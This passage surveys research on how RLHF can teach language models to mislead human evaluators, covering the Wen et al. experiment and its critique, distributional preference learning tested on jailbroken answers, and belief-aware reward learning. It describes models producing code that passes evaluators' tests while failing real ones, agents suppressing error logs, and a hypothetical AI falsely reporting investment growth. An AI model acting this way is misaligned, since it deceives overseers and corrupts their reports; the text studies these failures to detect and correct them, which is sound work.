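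The largest human experiment on the question limited evaluators' time instead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current systems. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

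| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

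Approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely improved. If a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the approval rate minus the rate of correct outputs equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, as in the proof of Theorem 4.5. Almost all of the rise in approval therefore came from a growing gap between how good the outputs looked and how good they were. The experiment doesn't directly test the theorem, because it compares the model after RLHF with the model before RLHF rather than with the truly best policy.

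Evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the programs written after RLHF, spending 558 seconds on them compared with 540 on the earlier ones and running slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

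The best remedy depends on whether evaluators lack information, time or skill. A complete log helps an evaluator who couldn't see an installation error, but not one who lacks the time to read the log or the skill to understand it. Emmons hoped that partial observability could also represent limited reasoning, by treating a conclusion the evaluator can't work out as a fact they can't see, but the paper proves nothing precise about this.

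### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found serious problems in its code. The training code cut each passage to 482 tokens. When they asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it against the text.

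The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, because judges in an earlier experiment had also lacked the full text. They reply that those judges had other aids and that the original paper doesn't mention this choice.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened its passages again and gave the reward model none, accuracy no longer fell but stayed close to chance. Access to the passages therefore explains most of the improvement.

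Their criticism also has limits. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's wrong answers would still be unusually convincing. The issue was milder in the programming task, where the text limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

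The original human judgments are still good evidence that people approved more wrong outputs from these particular models after training, but only weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because the question-answering model had little chance to learn the right answers and its reward model could not identify them. The repaired run also fits the theory, which predicts better results when whatever assigns the reward has the relevant information.

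### Automated graders and ordinary users

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model for the programming experiment, so they used an automated grader that rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The grader matched human judgments fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person and another. The experiment shows that a model trained against a simple check can learn to produce work that also fools people, but it doesn't show what the model would have learned from people's actual judgments.

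Fooling an automated grader is usually easier than fooling a person, because training optimizes against the grader directly. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a reward model built from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange led a language model to write longer but worse answers. People can often spot and reject such outputs, so a high score from a reward model doesn't by itself show that anyone was misled.

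Chandna and colleagues say that optimizing for feedback from ordinary users has already led production systems to mislead people, but they distinguish this from standard RLHF with recruited evaluators.

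## Detecting and correcting for the missing information

Hidden context and partial observability require different corrections. For hidden context, developers first need to find where evaluators' choices conflict. For partial observability, they need to know what the evaluator believed, so that they can attribute the approval to the behavior the evaluator had in mind.

### A distribution of scores for each output

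Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model gives each output a distribution of scores instead of a single number. The distribution should show how the output's value varies with the hidden context. It can stay wide even with unlimited data, because it represents disagreement rather than a shortage of comparisons.

The mean-and-variance version assumes that each output's scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The network then needs only two numbers per output, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. When an evaluator picks a over b, the penalty is

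−ln Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, so the penalty is the negative logarithm of the chance that a random score for *a* exceeds a random score for *b*.

Suppose a has a mean of 1, b has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The model predicts that evaluators pick a 92% of the time, and the penalty is 0.08 when they do and 2.54 when they pick b. Raising σ(a) to 3 lowers the prediction to 63% and changes the penalties to 0.46 and 0.99. Wide distributions therefore fit better when choices conflict. An ordinary reward model could fit this one pair equally well by moving the two scores closer. The widths add information only across many pairs, when an output's results against weak and strong rivals are too erratic for any single score to fit.

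A categorical version replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. Its penalty again depends on the chance that a's score is higher than b's, with ties counting as half.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and his coauthors adapt r², a standard statistic from regression:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

Var(μ) is the variance of the mean scores across outputs, and the average σ² is the typical variance within an output's distribution. If these are 4 and 1, r² is 0.8, and under the model the other 20% of the variation comes from hidden context. Developers can also use a large σ to identify individual outputs to examine. In the artificial test with numbered outputs, DPL gave wide distributions to outputs above 0.8, whose value depended on the hidden context.

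### Risk-averse scoring and the jailbreak test

DPL also lets developers penalize disagreement by ranking outputs by the 0.01 quantile of their score distribution instead of the mean. Only 1% of the distribution falls below this quantile, which is about μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets −2.7, so it ranks below one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gets −0.2.

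Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this in 2023 on reward models built from Llama-2-7B, a far weaker language model than current ones. They used the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, separately and then combined. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combination. With the categorical version, it was 0.63 on helpfulness, 0.53 on harmlessness and 0.41 on the combination. Both versions detected the mixture, but no single r² threshold would have worked for both, because 0.53 was the value for mixed data in one and for unmixed data in the other.

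The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, often by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. They assembled 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one jailbroken, and counted how often each model scored the jailbroken answer higher. They also checked how often the models' scores matched human choices about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

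| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the jailbroken answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
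| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

DPL without risk aversion did worse than the standard model, so all of the improvement came from using the quantile. Risk-averse categorical DPL scored the jailbroken answer higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The mean-and-variance version did so in 38, which is close enough to 47 that the difference could be chance.

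The researchers also made the hidden context stronger than in the original dataset. Most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to elicit bad behavior, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The results show that DPL can help when the prompt doesn't reveal the criterion, but not how much it would help with Anthropic's original data.

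The researchers also did not train a chatbot on these reward models. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test than scoring existing answers, because it would also search for harmful answers to which the reward model wrongly assigns high scores with little spread.

Risk aversion suits jailbreaks because a harmful answer should lose even if most comparisons favor it, but it gives worse results in other cases from the same paper. In the Pell Grant example, the 0.01 quantile is −1 for mentioning the grant (the small loss in utility for high-income users) and 0 for leaving it out, so a risk-averse chatbot would leave it out too. In the three-output case, the quantiles are 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c, so risk aversion selects c, which has the lowest expected utility and the lowest Borda count. DPL is easier to defend for finding contested outputs than for ranking them automatically.

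### Whether choices can reveal a distribution

Theorem 3.4 and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* show that anonymous choices do not always determine how outputs rank by average value. They therefore do not always determine each output's distribution of values, because the average can be calculated from the distribution.

DPL also treats the scores of two outputs as independent, although the same hidden context affects both. Suppose a scores 10 and b scores 9 in half of all contexts, and a scores 0 and b scores −1 in the other half. Evaluators always pick a. A DPL model with the correct distributions would predict that a wins only 75% of the time, because it would sometimes compare a's 0 with b's 9. Fitting the choices therefore pushes the model away from the correct distributions. Siththaranjan and his coauthors leave open the conditions under which DPL estimates them accurately.

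The same choice rates can also have different causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a 50–50 split can come from people who answer at random, from two camps with firm opposing views, or from people who have no preference but must pick something. Developers should average out the noise in the first case, serve the camps separately in the second, and ask for more information in the third. But they cannot tell from anonymous two-way choices which case they are facing.

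Asking some evaluators the same question twice helps distinguish lasting disagreement from random answers. In a 50–50 split, two randomly chosen people disagree half the time. People who answer at random also contradict their own earlier answers half the time, while people with firm views never do. Saravanan and colleagues prove that lasting disagreement equals twice the gap between how often two people disagree and how often people contradict themselves. Letting evaluators answer "neither" shows how many have no preference. In simulations, only the two measures together reliably identified the right response. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's views, so evaluators who remember and repeat their first answer would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

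Another option is to ask people to rank three or more responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that when each person supplies limited data, two-way comparisons cannot identify people's hidden preferences, however many people take part. Rankings of three or more responses can identify them, even if the rankings are incomplete. The paper also develops a training method that sorts evaluators into types and trains a language model for each, and a way to combine the models into one policy that limits how much any type loses.

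The most direct remedy is to record the context. If developers know which criterion each evaluator applied, they can train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide openly how to combine them. This fails when evaluators don't realize that they are applying different criteria. Developers can also record who made each choice and train a reward model that takes the person as an input. This suits matters of taste, such as summary length, but if a user wants help with a crime, the model would favor giving it. A chatbot that treats everyone alike still needs a rule for weighing people's preferences against each other.

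### Fitting the reward to what the evaluator believed

For partial observability, Lang and colleagues ask what developers could learn if they knew exactly what evaluators believe when they see each log. A version of RLHF that accounts for these beliefs looks for true returns that would lead to the evaluator's choices when averaged over what the evaluator thinks may have happened.

In their notation, G lists the return of every possible state sequence, and the matrix B holds the evaluator's beliefs, with one row for each possible log. The product B·G then gives the apparent value of each log. Theorem 5.2 states that another return function G̃ produces exactly the same choice probabilities if and only if

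G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant, and adding it to every return doesn't change which policy is best. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that, for every log, averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs. The image of Γ, im Γ, contains every change that can come from assigning rewards to individual states and adding them up. The ambiguity is the set of changes that belong to both. If zero is the only such change, the evaluator's choices determine the returns up to a constant, as they do when the evaluator sees everything.

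In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If an evaluator who sees this log considers both cases equally likely, the feedback determines only the average of their returns, which is 11. The true return is 11 in both cases, but returns of 1 with normal logging and 21 with suppression would fit the feedback equally well. If installation succeeds half the time, those incorrect returns would give hiding errors a value of 8 and logging them a value of −1.5, when the true values are 3 and 3.5. Because of this ambiguity, an algorithm could still train the agent to hide errors even if it knew the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

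In the NumPy example, a silent log may mean that the agent stopped after installing Python or that it also installed NumPy quietly. The example still has no ambiguity, because other logs supply the missing values. An attempt to install NumPy without Python fails visibly, and comparing the value of its log with that of an empty log shows that a failure subtracts 1. Installing Python and then failing to install NumPy is worth 0 in total, so installing Python alone must be worth 1. An evaluator who is 90% confident that a silent log means NumPy was installed values that log at 5.5. Since 5.5 = 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1, the run with the quiet installation must be worth 6 in total.

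Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly.

| Example | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, success 0.5, suspicion 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, success 0.1, suspicion 0.9 | Log errors | Stop after drivers | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, confidence 0.9 | Stop after Python | Install quietly | Install quietly |
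| NumPy, confidence 0.1 | Install with report | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four cases. The researchers attribute its success in the second CUDA case to luck, since the ambiguity remained and the algorithm could have learned a different return function. They also construct an example in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than ordinary RLHF. They suggest that future algorithms might act cautiously when several return functions fit the feedback.

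A better policy can also receive lower approval ratings. In the second CUDA case, the evaluator badly undervalues the correct decision to stop, so developers who judged belief-aware training by those ratings would conclude that it had failed.

### Errors about the evaluator's beliefs

In practice, developers can only estimate B. Theorem 5.4 shows that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. If the error in B has size at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

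‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where ‖·‖ measures overall size and Q depends on how clearly the evaluator's beliefs separate different returns. The policy's loss in true value has a similar bound.

A small error in the assumed belief can change the agent's choice, as the NumPy example shows. Suppose evaluators are 90% confident that silence means success, but developers assume 80%. The developers infer a value of 6.6 for the quiet installation instead of 6, and the agent still chooses it. If the true confidence is 10% and developers assume 20%, they infer 3.5. The agent then expects 1.75 from a quiet installation and 2.5 from one with the unwanted report, so it chooses the report. The assumed belief is off by 10 percentage points in both cases, but the error distorts the inferred value much more when evaluators consider a quiet success unlikely, because their choices then depend little on its value.

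Real evaluators' beliefs are hard to estimate because they differ between people, and Lang and colleagues doubt that anyone forms probabilities over every state of a complex environment. Developers also cannot simply infer beliefs and values together from the same choices, because an evaluator who dislikes a silent log may suspect a hidden failure or may just want more done. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that separating how people choose from what they value requires further assumptions.

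### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security vulnerability. The return is a weighted sum of the features' strengths, and the evaluator applies the same weights to the features they believe are present. The model also covers evaluators who see everything but misunderstand it.

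In one example, an evaluator reviews four pieces of code and misses the only vulnerability. The feedback therefore contains no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and even a return function that rewards them fits the feedback. Adding one program in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator rates a valid program at 3 and an otherwise identical one with a visible vulnerability at −2. The weight of a vulnerability is then −5, and developers can use this to correct the rating of the program with the missed vulnerability, provided they know that the vulnerability was there and that the evaluator missed it.

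Lang and Forré prove that developers can use a more flexible belief model without knowing the evaluator's exact features, as long as the model can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Flexibility helps with the first requirement but can make the second harder to meet, because a more flexible model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the concepts people use. Their argument for this is theoretical, and their main results assume that evaluators report exact values instead of making choices.

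### Paying for full observation or questioning the system

Developers could avoid modeling beliefs by letting evaluators see everything in some comparisons. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing these expensive evaluations with cheaper, partly observed ones. A few fully observed comparisons may be enough if developers choose the right cases. In the CUDA example, two kinds would remove the ambiguity: a success with suppressed errors against one without, and stopping against a hidden failure. Adding fully observed runs that evaluators could already interpret correctly would not help.

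The developers would have to record which evaluations were fully observed. If they pooled all the evaluations without recording this, what each evaluator could see would become hidden context, and the reward model would mix informed and uninformed choices. Full observation also requires a complete record of what the system did.

Evaluators could instead ask the system what it did. This would be faster than reading thousands of lines of logs, and in the CUDA case one honest answer about the hidden error would be enough to expose the problem. But if training also rewards answers that evaluators like and cannot check, it can favor reassuring answers over true ones. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely says the investments are growing. Their theorems do not cover this case, because they assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on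 the state of the environment. They compare the task of getting honest answers to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, which they describe as unsolved. Solving it would require translating the model's concepts into human ones.

Full observation is the safer choice where records exist, because evaluators can check the evidence themselves. Questioning is more useful for finding cases that need a full review, as long as developers verify a sample of the answers, including the reassuring ones.
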